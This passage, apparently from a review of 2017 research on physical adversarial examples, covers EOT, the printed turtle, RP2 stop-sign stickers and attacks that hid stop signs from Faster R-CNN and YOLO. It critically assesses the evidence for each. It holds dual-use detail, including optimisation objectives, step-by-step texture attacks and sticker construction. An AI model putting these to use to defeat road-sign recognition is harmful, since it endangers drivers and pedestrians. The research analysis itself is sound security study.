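As a simpler alternative to EOT, an attacker could optimise one perturbation for five sizes at which the camera might see the picture. The perturbation would probably fail at the sizes in between, for the same reason that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile.

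In the approximation of Luo and colleagues, each size imposes one condition on the perturbation. A picture has hundreds of thousands of values to adjust, so the optimisation can satisfy five conditions with fine detail that happens to line up at those five sizes and no others. When the sizes change at every update, such detail stops helping, and the optimisation builds up structure that also works at neighbouring sizes.

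As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows continuously in the camera's view. The Illinois argument would still hold against a perturbation built for five fixed sizes, because nearly all the frames would show the sign at other sizes. OpenAI's cat worked at every size within its chosen range, at least as a digital image.

The robust guacamole cat also needed a weaker perturbation than the Illinois group had used. Lu and colleagues had let the fast method change each pixel value by 51 brightness steps, more than six times the cat's limit of 8, and the results had still been poor at most distances. The comparison is loose, because the cat was tested only under rotation and only as a digital image, while Lu and colleagues tested a detector on photographs of prints. Still, it suggests that the range of views a perturbation is optimised for can matter more than its strength.

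### The turtle and the baseball

The later versions of the paper reported how well EOT worked on many images and extended it to solid objects. For an object, the attacker controls the texture (the colour pattern on its surface), and $t$ renders the object in a random pose. For any one pose, each rendered pixel is again a weighted mix of texture pixels, so the same mathematics applies. A standard 3D renderer supplies the weights.

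For objects they meant to print, Athalye and colleagues also sampled camera noise and lighting from half to double the normal brightness. Their 3D printer reproduced colours inaccurately, so they sampled errors in each colour channel too. They chose each wrong label at random. The table combines their results, and its figures for simulated objects come from the paper's final version, from 2018.

| Test | Views of each | Chosen wrong label | Correct label | Correct label without the attack |
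|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 1,000 random | 96.4% | 0.9% | 70.0% |
| 200 textures on simulated 3D objects | 100 random | 83.4% | 1.1% | 68.8% |
| Printed turtle, as "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% | 100% |
| Printed baseball, as "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% | 100% |

The flat images were consistently robust, and even the least successful one produced its chosen label in 80.1% of views. The simulated objects varied more. For one clownfish with a texture designed to pass for a panpipe, the classifier gave "panpipe" a probability of 100% in one sample pose and 12% or less in three others. It gave "clownfish" a probability of 0% in all four.

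For a stop sign, the column for the correct label matters more than the one for the chosen label, because an attacker who wants a car to drive through a junction does not care which wrong label the model gives. By that measure, the attack using the baseball, the weaker of the two printed objects, still succeeded in 90 out of 100 photographs.

LabSix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the announcement of 31 October, overstated the results. It said the turtle was classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso "at every angle", although the baseball was not classified as an espresso in 41 photographs. Athalye and colleagues took the photographs by walking around the objects and moving them up and down, so these were not a random sample of views.

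### How far this answered the July question

Lu and colleagues had asked whether anyone could construct examples that stay adversarial under most viewing conditions. For classifiers, the answer was now yes. Earlier perturbations had worked only within a narrow band of distances because they were computed for one view, and an attacker could widen that band by including more views in the computation.

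This also removes much of the protection a vote would give. If the photographs were independent frames, a majority vote over five of them would give the correct label "baseball" about 0.9% of the time and "turtle" less than 0.01% of the time. Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring ones show nearly the same view, so a car might classify several in a row correctly from a favourable side. But voting was expected to work because most frames would be classified correctly, and most photographs of these objects were misclassified.

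Athalye and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about defences that randomly transform an image before classifying it. An attacker who knows the kind of transformation can optimise for all its variations at once. A moving camera is in effect an unintended defence of this type. However, no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, and EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the distribution the attacker chose. After July, the question for cars was whether views on a real road varied too widely for any pattern that fits on a sign to work.

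Whether the reply refuted the Illinois paper depends on which of the paper's claims is meant. Forsyth told Quartz that the work had examined the small question of whether straightforward, traditional adversarial examples would work on self-driving cars. Nothing in OpenAI's post contradicts a negative answer, and the zoom of 1.002 supports one. However, the paper's title told readers not to worry, and that advice depended on attackers continuing to use the traditional methods.

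### The objection about visible artefacts

In October, Lu and colleagues at Illinois responded by distinguishing the two cat images in OpenAI's post. The one that survived only changes of scale had slightly blurred fur, which most observers would probably miss. The one that survived changes of both scale and orientation had "significant visible artifacts", and they thought few people would believe it was unaltered.

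The observation fits Athalye and colleagues' finding that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Resisting rotation alone therefore takes a smaller perturbation than resisting rotation, shifts and rescaling together. Solid objects usually need larger perturbations than flat pictures.

The objection is a weak defence of the July paper, though. In it, Lu and colleagues had claimed that most frames would be classified correctly "no matter how easy or hard to perceive" the perturbations were, and their own were easy to see. A driverless car has nobody checking each sign for odd colours, and people who pass a defaced sign may take it for ordinary vandalism. Visibility would matter more for how long such a sign stayed up before someone reported it.

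The artefacts are more interesting as evidence about what the network has learned. In July, Lu and colleagues had predicted that examples robust to most views would reveal something about how networks represent patterns. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) noticed that the robust cat had features that look computer-like to people, whereas perturbations made for one model and one view usually look meaningless. When the classifier did not label the turtle a rifle, the most common alternatives were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", which suggests that the texture carried features shared by weapons in general.

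This gives the prediction some support, but it also complicates the idea of an adversarial example. Elsayed and colleagues cautioned that such an image may be moving closer to a real example of the target class. It is less surprising for a classifier to mistake a cat for a computer when the altered image looks a little like a computer even to people than when the cat looks untouched. The turtle is harder to explain this way, since anyone can still see that it is a turtle.

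### From an ImageNet classifier to a road

The experiments involved no car, road sign or detector, and the attacker had full access to the model. The press still covered the cat image as a story about self-driving cars. Patel, in *This Kitten Highlights the A.I. Flaw Holding Autonomous Cars Back*, suggested that these cars might need more than ten years of testing.

The range of distances was also narrow in every test with reported counts. For the flat images, Athalye and colleagues sampled scales from 0.9 to 1.4, equivalent to driving from about 15.6 m to 10 m from a sign. For the turtle and the baseball, they optimised over camera distances from 2.5 to 3.0 units, equivalent to driving from 12 m to 10 m. In December, Lu and colleagues accepted that such objects fooled classifiers from different angles but added "at a roughly fixed distance", which is a fair description.

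Such narrow ranges also leave out the loss of detail at a distance. A stop sign 30 m away spans only about 8 pixels of YOLO's input, fewer than a cat that fills much of a 299-pixel picture. An attacker can add such small views to $T$, but must then find a pattern that still works with very few pixels.

EOT can allow for a detector's box being slightly off-centre by including random shifts. But hiding a sign from a detector means lowering the scores of every box that might capture it, and EOT's original objective covers only one set of label probabilities. Researchers adapted EOT to detectors in 2018. Later in July 2017, another team targeted stop signs instead of cats, using stickers that fooled a classifier. The Illinois group soon found that the stickers did not fool a detector.

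## July to October 2017: stickers that fooled a classifier but not a detector

On 27 July 2017, fifteen days after the Illinois paper appeared, Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues posted the first version of *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017). They had printed patterns for full-sized stop signs and filmed the signs from an approaching car. Their classifier labelled the signs "Speed Limit 45" in most of the frames. Nobody had done this before. Lu and colleagues had driven towards signs with fragile patterns, and OpenAI had not tried its robust patterns on a road. The researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, so the classifier did not have to find it.

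In October, Lu and colleagues ran two detectors on the same recordings, and both still found the stop signs. This could mean that detectors resist such patterns in general, or only that these patterns suited a different model.

### How RP2 computes a pattern

The method, robust physical perturbations (RP2), looks for a pattern $\delta$ that makes a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong label $y^*$ to many photographs of one sign. Eykholt and colleagues write its objective as

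$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS}(M\cdot\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

The last term is the average loss for the attacker's label over a set $X^V$ of photographs. It resembles EOT, the July method for making images that still fool a classifier after zoom and rotation. Here, though, the distances and angles come from real photographs, and the computer simulates only some conditions, such as lighting. The function $T_i$ tilts and shrinks the pattern to match the sign in photograph $x_i$. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that an attack built on simulated views alone can miss subtleties of the physical scene. In the 2017 version of the RP2 paper, the attacker starts from 34 photographs and crops each to the sign before optimising.

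The mask $M$ confines the pattern to the parts of the sign where the attacker intends to print. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the perturbation small, and the NPS term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

In a poster attack, the mask covers the whole octagon and the changes are faint. A sticker attack needs a few small areas. To find them, Evtimov and colleagues ran the optimisation over the whole octagon with a penalty on the number of altered pixels, then drew rectangles around the places where the changes clustered. With these rectangles as the mask, RP2 produced solid black and white blocks.

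They then improved the stickers by hand. Resizing photographs taken from far away or at a steep angle had mixed the white areas with neighbouring colours, so they enlarged every sticker and printed the white ones on photo paper to reflect more light. This mixing reduces contrast, which makes fine patterns disappear with distance, but larger blocks of colour were enough to overcome it here.

### The drive-by test

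Evtimov and colleagues attacked two small classifiers of their own. LISA-CNN distinguishes 17 types of American road sign and classified 91% of its test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, but replaced the German stop signs with American ones. Its accuracy was 95.7%. Both classify a close crop of the sign, resized to 32 × 32 pixels.

In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, with angles of up to 60° at the closest distance. In the drive-by tests, they fixed a phone to a car in a mostly empty car park, started filming about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign and drove towards it in a straight line at 0 to 20 miles an hour. They took every tenth frame of the video, cropped it to the sign and ran the classifier on the result. The table gives the targeted success rate, which counts only images classified as the attacker's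 chosen label, "Speed Limit 45" for LISA-CNN and "Speed Limit 80" for GTSRB-CNN.

| Test | Poster on LISA-CNN | Stickers on LISA-CNN | Stickers on GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 fixed positions | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Drive-by video | 100% | 84.8% | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN classified a clean stop sign correctly in every sampled frame of two drives, so ordinary errors do not explain these rates. The shape of the stickers also affected the results. When Evtimov and colleagues confined the pattern to the words "LOVE" and "HATE", to imitate graffiti, LISA-CNN still classified the sign as a stop sign from 4 of the 15 fixed positions.

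In the 2017 version, the drive-by attacks failed when the car was less than about 5 feet from the sign, where both classifiers recognised it again despite the stickers. Because these correct readings were clustered at the very end, the rolling vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed in July would have favoured the speed limit until the car had almost reached the sign.

The smallest count that gives 84.8% is 28 of 33 frames, so the result may rest on only a few dozen. Because the percentages are shares of frames, they measure time rather than distance. At a steady 20 miles an hour, the car would cover the last 5 feet in about a sixth of a second, too briefly to account for 15% of the frames, so it must have crept or stood still near the sign. Frames from farther away, where a driver would need to brake, are therefore scarce in the sample. This raises the attack's score if it sometimes failed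 at long range, and lowers it if it failed only close up, as the 2017 version suggests.

The April 2018 revision reports the same drive-by rates. It adds that taking every fifteenth frame made no significant difference, and it includes a test with less careful cropping, which the Illinois group could not have known about in October 2017.

### Two detectors on the same recordings

Evtimov and colleagues gave Lu and colleagues at Illinois their images and videos and commented on a draft of the October paper. Lu and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN and the second version of YOLO on the images and videos. Both detectors were trained on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, and were used in their standard configuration, without training on altered signs. They detected the signs with posters and stickers about as well as real ones.

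The classifier and the detectors were tested on the same recordings, which made this a good comparison. LISA-CNN had misread the sign in those scenes, so a faded print or a lucky angle could not explain the difference. However, the paper gives no significance tests, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. For example, with 33 independent frames of each sign and a 90% detection rate, chance alone could produce a gap of about 14 percentage points. Real frames are not independent, which makes the uncertainty larger. But an attack that worked as well on the detectors as on the classifiers would have been obvious.

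Shepherd, in *Three Paper Thursday*, a guest post on a computer security blog, summarises the outcome as a targeted success rate of zero against both detectors. This is true but uninformative, because "stop sign" is the only road sign among COCO's classes, so neither detector could have reported a speed limit sign whatever the attacker printed. The useful measure is how often the detectors missed the stop sign altogether.

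Lu and colleagues gave several separate reasons why a detector should be harder to fool than a classifier, and some have held up better than others.

### Close cropping

Their main objection was that cropping and resizing remove most of the changes in scale and viewing angle that a moving camera introduces. The table shows the calculated effect on scale by comparing the sign's width in a detector's input with its width in a close crop, using the same 30-inch sign and 1,000-pixel focal length as before.

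| Distance | Width in the camera frame | Width in YOLO's 416-pixel input | Width in the resized crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 m | 10 px | 3 px | 32 px |
| 24 m | 32 px | 10 px | 32 px |
| 12 m | 63 px | 21 px | 32 px |
| 5 m | 152 px | 49 px | 32 px |

As the car approaches from 24 m to 5 m, the sign becomes almost five times as wide in YOLO's input but stays the same size in LISA-CNN's. A pattern that works at only one size would therefore fail on YOLO for most of the approach but could still fool LISA-CNN throughout. Beyond 24 m, the program has to enlarge the cropped sign, which does not restore the lost detail.

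Resizing also partly corrects for the viewing angle. A sign turned by 60° looks half as wide, but stretching the crop to a square restores the width if the crop follows the sign's outline. In practice the correction was incomplete, because Evtimov and colleagues saw their stickers become narrower in the resized images at steep angles. Their attack therefore still had to handle some change of view, and it succeeded by a narrow margin. From 5 feet away and 15° to the side, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 39% and "Stop" 30%.

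The same researchers largely conceded the point about scale and position in two later papers. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues reported that fooling a detector meant simulating a larger set of physical conditions. Eykholt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that RP2 had not covered enough variation in size and position to fool detectors.

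Eykholt and colleagues added that an object moving through the scene passes from one grid cell to another, each with its own network weights. That describes the original YOLO better than its second version, which applies the same weights at every cell, so moving a sign by exactly one cell should change little except its surroundings. Moving it by half a cell is more of a problem for the attack, because the pattern then lines up differently with the grid the network uses to downsample the image.

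The drive-by test is still relevant to cars despite the objection. Cropping a sign, resizing it and classifying the result was a standard way to recognise road signs, and a car could use one model to find signs and another to read them. A detector trained on COCO cannot distinguish a speed limit of 45 from one of 80, so a car that relies on cameras for speed limits needs some finer classification. In such a car, the first model may correctly find an altered sign, but the second may still misread it. It remains unclear how well the attack works when a program crops the sign.

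### Small inputs

Lu and colleagues also argued that a classifier with a 32 × 32 input is an easy target. Later research on image size suggests the opposite. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, keeping their content the same, and attacked several kinds of network at each size. Attacks on larger images needed less distortion to reach a given success rate. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and that difference also shrank as image size increased.

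Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples implies that larger images are more vulnerable, because they give the attacker more small contributions to add up. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for common networks before training, vulnerability grows as the square root of the number of inputs. YOLO's 416-pixel input has 169 times as many values as a 32-pixel crop, so by that rule an untrained network with YOLO's input size would be 13 times as vulnerable. The cause of the trend is less certain than the trend itself. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real photographs break the assumptions behind much of the geometrical theory, and they leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

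But those results assume that the attacker can alter the whole image, and someone who prints on a stop sign can alter only the sign. At 30 m the sign covers roughly 8 × 8 pixels of YOLO's input, or 192 colour values, compared with 3,072 in the crop. The attacker therefore controls one-sixteenth as many values, and YOLO's input also includes the surrounding street.

A small input helps a physical attacker in another way. Each pixel of the crop covers about 2.4 cm of a 30-inch sign, so finer details have little effect on the classifier. An attacker can cut shapes of that size with scissors, and the camera records them at full detail from up to 24 m away. Lu and colleagues were probably right that LISA-CNN was an easier target than YOLO, but the number of pixels in the classifier's input doesn't explain this well on its own. It matters more that the sign fills the whole crop.

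### Inexact boxes

A person cropping an image by hand can place the sign in nearly the same position every time, but a detector has to estimate the box itself and does so imprecisely. Lu and colleagues called the resulting offset "box shift" and counted it among the variations under which a pattern must still work. If the box is off by a tenth of the sign's width, the pattern shifts by about 3 pixels in a 32-pixel crop. A shift of a third of a pixel can be enough to stop an ordinary adversarial example from working.

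Evtimov and colleagues tested something close to this in the 2018 version of their paper. They reran the sticker attack, replacing the careful crops with pseudo-random ones guaranteed to include at least most of the sign.

| Sticker attack | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted success, careful crops at fixed positions | 100% | 80% |
| Targeted success, pseudo-random crops | 70% | 60% |
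| Untargeted success, pseudo-random crops | 90% | 100% |

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any label other than "Stop". The looser crops often changed which wrong label the classifier gave but seldom restored the right one. The untargeted rates are the ones that matter for safety, and they suggest that box shift alone would not have protected a car that passed its crops to one of these classifiers.

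Evtimov and colleagues gave no rate for clean signs under the same random crops, which weakens this evidence. LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN were trained on well-framed signs and might misclassify a badly framed one even without stickers. There is some reason to suspect this, because GTSRB-CNN still classified the stickered sign as "Stop" from 2 of the 15 positions with careful crops, but from none with random crops. The test also resized every crop to the same input size, so the sign's scale varied far less than it would for a detector.

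The effect of a shifted box depends on the detector's design. YOLO outputs the box, so an inaccurate one does not move the pattern in the input. Faster R-CNN is closer to what Lu and colleagues described, because its second stage classifies only the features inside each proposed box, reduced to a fixed size. But it first computes those features from the whole frame, so the sign's size in the frame still affects them.

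Faster R-CNN is also harder to fool because several of its proposals usually overlap one sign, and the attack fails if any of them yields a confident "stop sign". Suppose a pattern fools the second stage in 90% of the boxes, the rate LISA-CNN showed under random crops. If five boxes fell on the sign and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong only 59% of the time. Overlapping boxes share most of their pixels and tend to fail together, so the true figure would lie between 59% and 90%. An attacker could still succeed by optimising the pattern against all the boxes.

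### Context and the choice of labels

The whole frame also contains evidence that the attacker does not control. A stop sign stands on a post, near a junction, at a certain height, and a detector can learn to use such clues, which a close crop removes. Both sides accepted this argument. In December, Eykholt and colleagues wrote that the use of context was the likely reason why attacking detectors required simulating more conditions. Neither side isolated the effect. One could do so by pasting the same altered sign into different scenes, or onto a blank background, and checking whether the detector's confidence changed.

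The models' different sets of classes could also have produced this result. LISA-CNN must assign every image to one of 17 road signs, several of which look alike. When Evtimov and colleagues altered a right-turn sign, the images that missed the attack's target class were still misclassified, mostly as another yellow warning sign. They suspected that the similarity between these signs made such errors easy. The COCO detectors have no road sign class other than the stop sign. To hide a stop sign from them, the pattern has to make it look like background or like something as different as a sports ball. That probably requires a larger change in the model's output than turning one road sign into another, even if the detector ignores context.

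### The sheet of errors

The most theoretical argument in the October paper is about what a successful pattern would imply about the detector. A camera's view of a flat sign depends mainly on two viewing angles, $\theta$ and $\phi$, and a scale $s$ that changes with distance. Let $S(\theta, \phi, s)$ be the image of a clean sign and $S'(\theta, \phi, s)$ the image of the same sign with a pattern on it. As these three numbers vary, the clean images form a three-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images, and the altered images form another beside it. If the pattern works from every view, the detector is right about every image on the clean surface but wrong about every image on the altered one.

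Lu and colleagues called this second surface a sheet. Isolated errors near ordinary images were already familiar, but a continuous sheet of errors would be a more serious defect, and box shift and lighting would add further dimensions. They therefore thought such a pattern would be of great theoretical interest, but saw no evidence that one existed for detectors.

Three dimensions are fewer than they sound. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, had estimated six months earlier how many independent directions lead from an image to an error. They used a simple fact about models whose loss changes linearly. Suppose the best possible perturbation needs strength $\epsilon_0$ to cause an error, and the attacker may use strength $\epsilon$. Then the number of mutually perpendicular perturbations that each succeed is at most

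$$k = \left\lfloor \left(\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_0}\right)^2 \right\rfloor$$

as long as the image has at least that many values. An attacker with five times the minimum strength has up to 25 such directions. Weaker perturbations leave less room, which may be one reason why conspicuous stickers survive changes of view better than faint noise.

In experiments on handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular adversarial directions around each image for a fully connected network. When they combined those directions at random, the network was wrong 99% of the time, so the errors filled a continuous region. For a convolutional network, the type used in both LISA-CNN and YOLO, they found about 15 directions, and random combinations fooled the network 80% of the time.

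These dimensions differ in kind from those of the sheet. Tramèr and colleagues varied the perturbation on a fixed image, whereas the image changes as a car moves and the printed pattern stays the same. Their result does not establish that one pattern can work from every view, but it makes that more plausible, because at each view the pattern only has to fall somewhere within a broad region of errors rather than match one exact perturbation.

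RP2 had already produced good evidence that stickers could fool a classifier across a continuous range of distances and angles, at least when the images were cropped. LISA-CNN misread the stickered sign from all 15 positions, which varied in both distance and horizontal angle. The range can have gaps, however. In another test from the 2018 version, a sticker made Inception v3 label a microwave oven a phone from 2 to 10 feet away and again from 20 feet, but the model labelled it correctly from 15 feet. On a road, a gap that small might let a classifier read a few frames correctly without changing the result of a vote across frames.

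### What failed transfer can establish

Evtimov and colleagues had optimised their patterns against the classifiers LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so the October experiment was a transfer attack. It showed that these signs did not fool these detectors, but not that every sign would fail, because nobody had yet computed a sign using the detectors' own gradients.

Transfer often fails even between models that are much more alike than a classifier and a detector. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments with convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 adversarial directions carried over to a second network trained on the same digits. They also built a modified set of digits on which adversarial examples did not transfer from a linear model to a quadratic one, although both models were vulnerable to direct attack. A model can therefore resist attacks transferred from another model without being robust in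 general.

Besides the cropping, LISA-CNN and the detectors differed in architecture, training photographs, labels and input size. Any of these differences could have stopped the transfer, so the experiment doesn't particularly support box shift, context or scale as the explanation. Running LISA-CNN on the boxes that Faster R-CNN drew would have helped test box shift. Errors there would have suggested that differences between the models, rather than box shift, stopped the transfer.

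The RP2 authors wrote in 2017 that the question of transfer needed further study. They later objected to the suggestion that the October result contradicted their work. In a comment under Shepherd's post, they said they had never claimed to fool detectors, and that "there is no reason to expect that our attack should work on detectors". They called the matter a misunderstanding and said they had cleared it up with the Illinois group.

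This is a fair account of what they tested, but the misunderstanding was easy to make. The comment cites the paper's title, but only the 2018 conference version has "visual classification" in its title. The 2017 title referred to attacks on "machine learning models" in general. In the body of the 2017 version, they tested whether physical changes could fool classifiers, but they also dismissed the failures within 5 feet of the sign, arguing that a car could no longer react. That argument treats the classifier as if it were driving the car, so a reader could well conclude that the stickers would work on a complete vision system.

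The October paper was more careful about its limits than the July one. Its title says that detectors "aren't (currently) fooled", and Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune or dispute that the stickers fooled LISA-CNN. They considered it unsettled whether any attack could survive real changes of scale and angle, and called for someone to either build a pattern that fooled a detector or show that none could exist. By December, both groups had printed stop signs that detectors missed.

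## December 2017: the first printed signs that detectors missed

In October, Lu and colleagues had seen no evidence that a pattern could fool a detector as the view changed. They thought it more likely that a pattern could fool a detector only occasionally, when the camera saw it under the right conditions. By December, three of the four authors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had printed a stop sign that Faster R-CNN missed in most frames of video from a passing car. That same month, the group behind the July stickers published a short note on stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO.

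### One texture for many frames

In July, the Illinois group had computed each perturbation for a single image and tried to push YOLO's entire output towards zero. The December method corrected both weaknesses by fitting one pattern to many real views at once and lowering only the stop-sign score.

Lu and colleagues filmed 22 videos of a camera approaching stop signs and took five varied frames from each. They used 12 videos to compute the pattern, 5 to decide when to stop, and 5 to test the result. The method treats the face of the sign as a flat texture and works as follows:

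1. Mark the sign's eight corners in every frame by hand. The corners determine how to stretch, tilt and place the texture so that it covers the sign in that frame. The sign's average brightness in the frame sets how strongly the perturbation appears there.
2. Paste the current texture into all the training frames.
3. Run Faster R-CNN on each frame and find the highest score that it gives to any stop-sign box.
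4. Average these scores over the frames, calculate how each pixel affects the average, and map the resulting gradients back onto the texture.
5. Move every colour value of the texture by one brightness step in the direction that lowers the average, and return to step 2.

Let $s_{i,b}$ be the score that the detector gives to stop-sign box $b$ in frame $i$. With $N$ frames, the attack lowers

$$\frac{\max_b s_{1,b} + \max_b s_{2,b} + \dots + \max_b s_{N,b}}{N}$$

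The maximum score matters because one confident box is enough for the detector to find the sign. But each update then targets only one box per frame, and another box may end up with the highest score. Lu and colleagues also tried lowering the average score over all the stop-sign boxes, which gave slightly better results.

The attack uses the iterative method's updates. It also averages over views, which is the idea behind EOT, and does so with real footage, as the July sticker attack did.

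The computation usually took hundreds or thousands of updates, because larger steps stalled. Lu and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the sign has a different size in every frame, so mapping the gradients back to one texture means enlarging or shrinking them, which loses information. Second, the gradient is reliable only over short distances, because this kind of network behaves linearly only within each of a very large number of small regions, and the slope can change abruptly between them.

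They produced three patterns. For sign 1, they placed no limit on the size of the changes and stopped once the pattern fooled the detector in 90% of the validation frames. For sign 2, they used the same stopping rule but added a penalty on the squared distance from a normal stop sign. For sign 3, they kept the penalty but replaced the stopping rule with a large fixed number of updates, which made the pattern much more extreme.

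### Small changes for one view, large ones for many

Tiny changes were enough to fool Faster R-CNN in a single image. When Lu and colleagues slightly altered a whole photograph, the detector no longer detected the stop sign in it, and when they altered only the sign, it detected a vase.

A pattern that worked across views needed changes that anyone would notice, but it worked very well as a digital overlay. Faster R-CNN found the unaltered sign in all 110 frames, but in only 1 with the first pattern pasted in and 10 with the second. In the 25 test frames, which came from videos not used to compute the patterns, it found the sign in none with the first pattern and 1 with the second. Lu and colleagues tried the third pattern on 40 frames, and the detector found the sign in 1.

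These results are evidence against much of the October argument. Lu and colleagues had doubted that a detector's errors could form a continuous "sheet" covering every distance and angle. The test frames cover only some distances and angles, but a pattern that depended on a few exact views would have failed in most of the frames.

A second experiment, on faces, gives the clearest evidence that robustness requires large changes. Lu and colleagues ran a face detector based on Faster R-CNN on 100 frames from five videos of a still face. They used a three-dimensional face model in place of the sign's eight corners. The table shows the number of frames in which the detector still found the face.

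| Perturbation | 60 training frames | 20 validation frames | 20 test frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 13 | 16 |
| Medium | 7 | 13 | 14 |
| Large | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The small perturbation hid the face in all 60 frames used to compute it but in only 4 of the 20 test frames, because it depended on details specific to those 60. Only the large perturbation generalized to new frames.

Lu and colleagues concluded that a detector's box-prediction step acts as "a form of natural defense". The evidence for that explanation is thin, because Athalye and colleagues also needed larger perturbations to fool a classifier, which predicts no boxes, across a wider range of views. Isolating the effect of the boxes would require computing patterns from the same frames against a classifier of cropped signs and comparing their size with that of the patterns computed against the detector.

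The patterns also show only how large a change was enough for this method, and a better method might need less. Each update moves every colour value by a full brightness step, however little that value matters to the detector, so changes can build up across the whole sign. The size penalty changed how the patterns looked a lot but did not make them small. Still, the trade-off between robustness and conspicuousness does not seem to be unique to this method. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Attack on Faster R-CNN Object Detector*, used a different optimisation and also found that more conspicuous patterns were more robust.

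### Three signs on the road

Lu and colleagues printed each pattern in a darker and a brighter version, cut it out and stuck it to a real stop sign. They filmed the signs while driving past and counted how often Faster R-CNN found them. They used a clean stop sign nearby for comparison.

The detector found sign 3 in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for the clean sign. It found sign 1 more often than the clean sign beside it, in 121 of 185 frames (65%) compared with 109 of 187 (58%). It found sign 2 in 86 of 201 frames (43%) and the clean sign in 77 of 159 (48%). Lu and colleagues reported that only the most extreme pattern was effective and that the other two fooled the detector occasionally.

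These totals are hard to interpret, partly because the signs differed in size. The altered signs were 30 inches wide and the clean ones were 20, so a clean sign looked as small as a 30-inch sign 1.5 times as far away. Smaller signs are harder to detect, so the comparison understates the effect of the patterns.

The background made an even greater difference. Against the sky, Faster R-CNN missed 122 of 144 clean signs in the frames that Lu and colleagues classed as far, so missing an altered sign in such frames is weak evidence that the alteration worked. The table shows the two backgrounds separately, using sums of the paper's detailed counts. For sign 1, those counts add up to one detection fewer than the total above.

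| Pattern | Altered sign, trees behind | Clean sign, trees behind | Altered sign, sky behind | Clean sign, sky behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 | 58 of 81 (72%) | 80 of 81 (99%) | 62 of 104 (60%) | 29 of 106 (27%) |
| Sign 2 | 26 of 79 (33%) | 34 of 37 (92%) | 60 of 122 (49%) | 43 of 122 (35%) |
| Sign 3 | 13 of 77 (17%) | 71 of 77 (92%) | 65 of 132 (49%) | 80 of 128 (63%) |

The detector found nearly all the clean signs in front of trees, and every pattern reduced detection there. Sign 2 reduced it by a wide margin, which the overall totals don't show.

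However, the patterns may have worked as camouflage against the trees. Lu and colleagues wrote that poor contrast with the trees might explain why the detector missed sign 3 in the published sequence. Chen and colleagues also objected that the sign was hard to see "even by human". If camouflage is the whole explanation, painting the sign a dull green would have worked as well.

The best test of this is the darker print of sign 3 against the sky, because the contrast was high and the detector usually found the clean sign. At medium distance, it found the altered sign in 3 of 13 frames and the clean one in all 13. Camouflage by trees cannot explain that gap. But the gap was smaller in the far frames (14 of 27 against 20 of 27) and almost disappeared in the near ones (26 of 27 against 27 of 27). Thirteen frames is also a small sample, especially because neighbouring video frames look much alike.

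A scrambled version of the pattern would have been a better control, because it would have kept the colours without the design. Xie, Wang and colleagues had already used this control on digital images in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017). Their perturbations cut the accuracy score of one version of Faster R-CNN from 69.1% to 5.9%, but the score was 68.7% when they shuffled the perturbations' rows and columns. The December paper reports no such test for the printed signs.

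The pattern on sign 3 reduced detections much more at far and medium distances than at near ones, the opposite of what the July paper had led readers to expect. Over both backgrounds, Faster R-CNN found sign 3 in 14 of 89 far frames, 8 of 51 medium ones and 56 of 69 near ones, compared with 48 of 85, 40 of 51 and 63 of 69 for the clean sign. One likely reason for the difference is that a small, distant sign gets a lower score to begin with, so the pattern has less to suppress.

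This is a problem for the rolling vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed, because the detector's misses on sign 3 would have filled the vote before any detections did. The effect on braking is unclear because the paper sorts the frames into far, medium and near without giving the distances in metres.

Lu and colleagues also ran YOLO on the same material, although they had computed the patterns using Faster R-CNN. With the patterns added digitally, YOLO found the sign in 47 of 104 frames with trees in the background and in 138 of 156 with sky. They wrote that these images fooled YOLO about half the time, which is true only of the frames with trees. YOLO found printed sign 3 in 105 of 209 frames. Lu and colleagues did not report how often YOLO found signs without the patterns, so some of these misses may be ordinary errors.

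They used a statistical model to find which conditions best predicted success. The choice of detector was the strongest predictor, because the patterns transferred only weakly to YOLO. The second was whether the pattern was digital or printed, and the third was the distance. Xie and colleagues had also found weak transfer between detectors built on different networks. Perturbations computed on a smaller version of Faster R-CNN lowered the score of the version mentioned above only from 69.1% to 66.0%.

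### Why blurring did not remove the patterns

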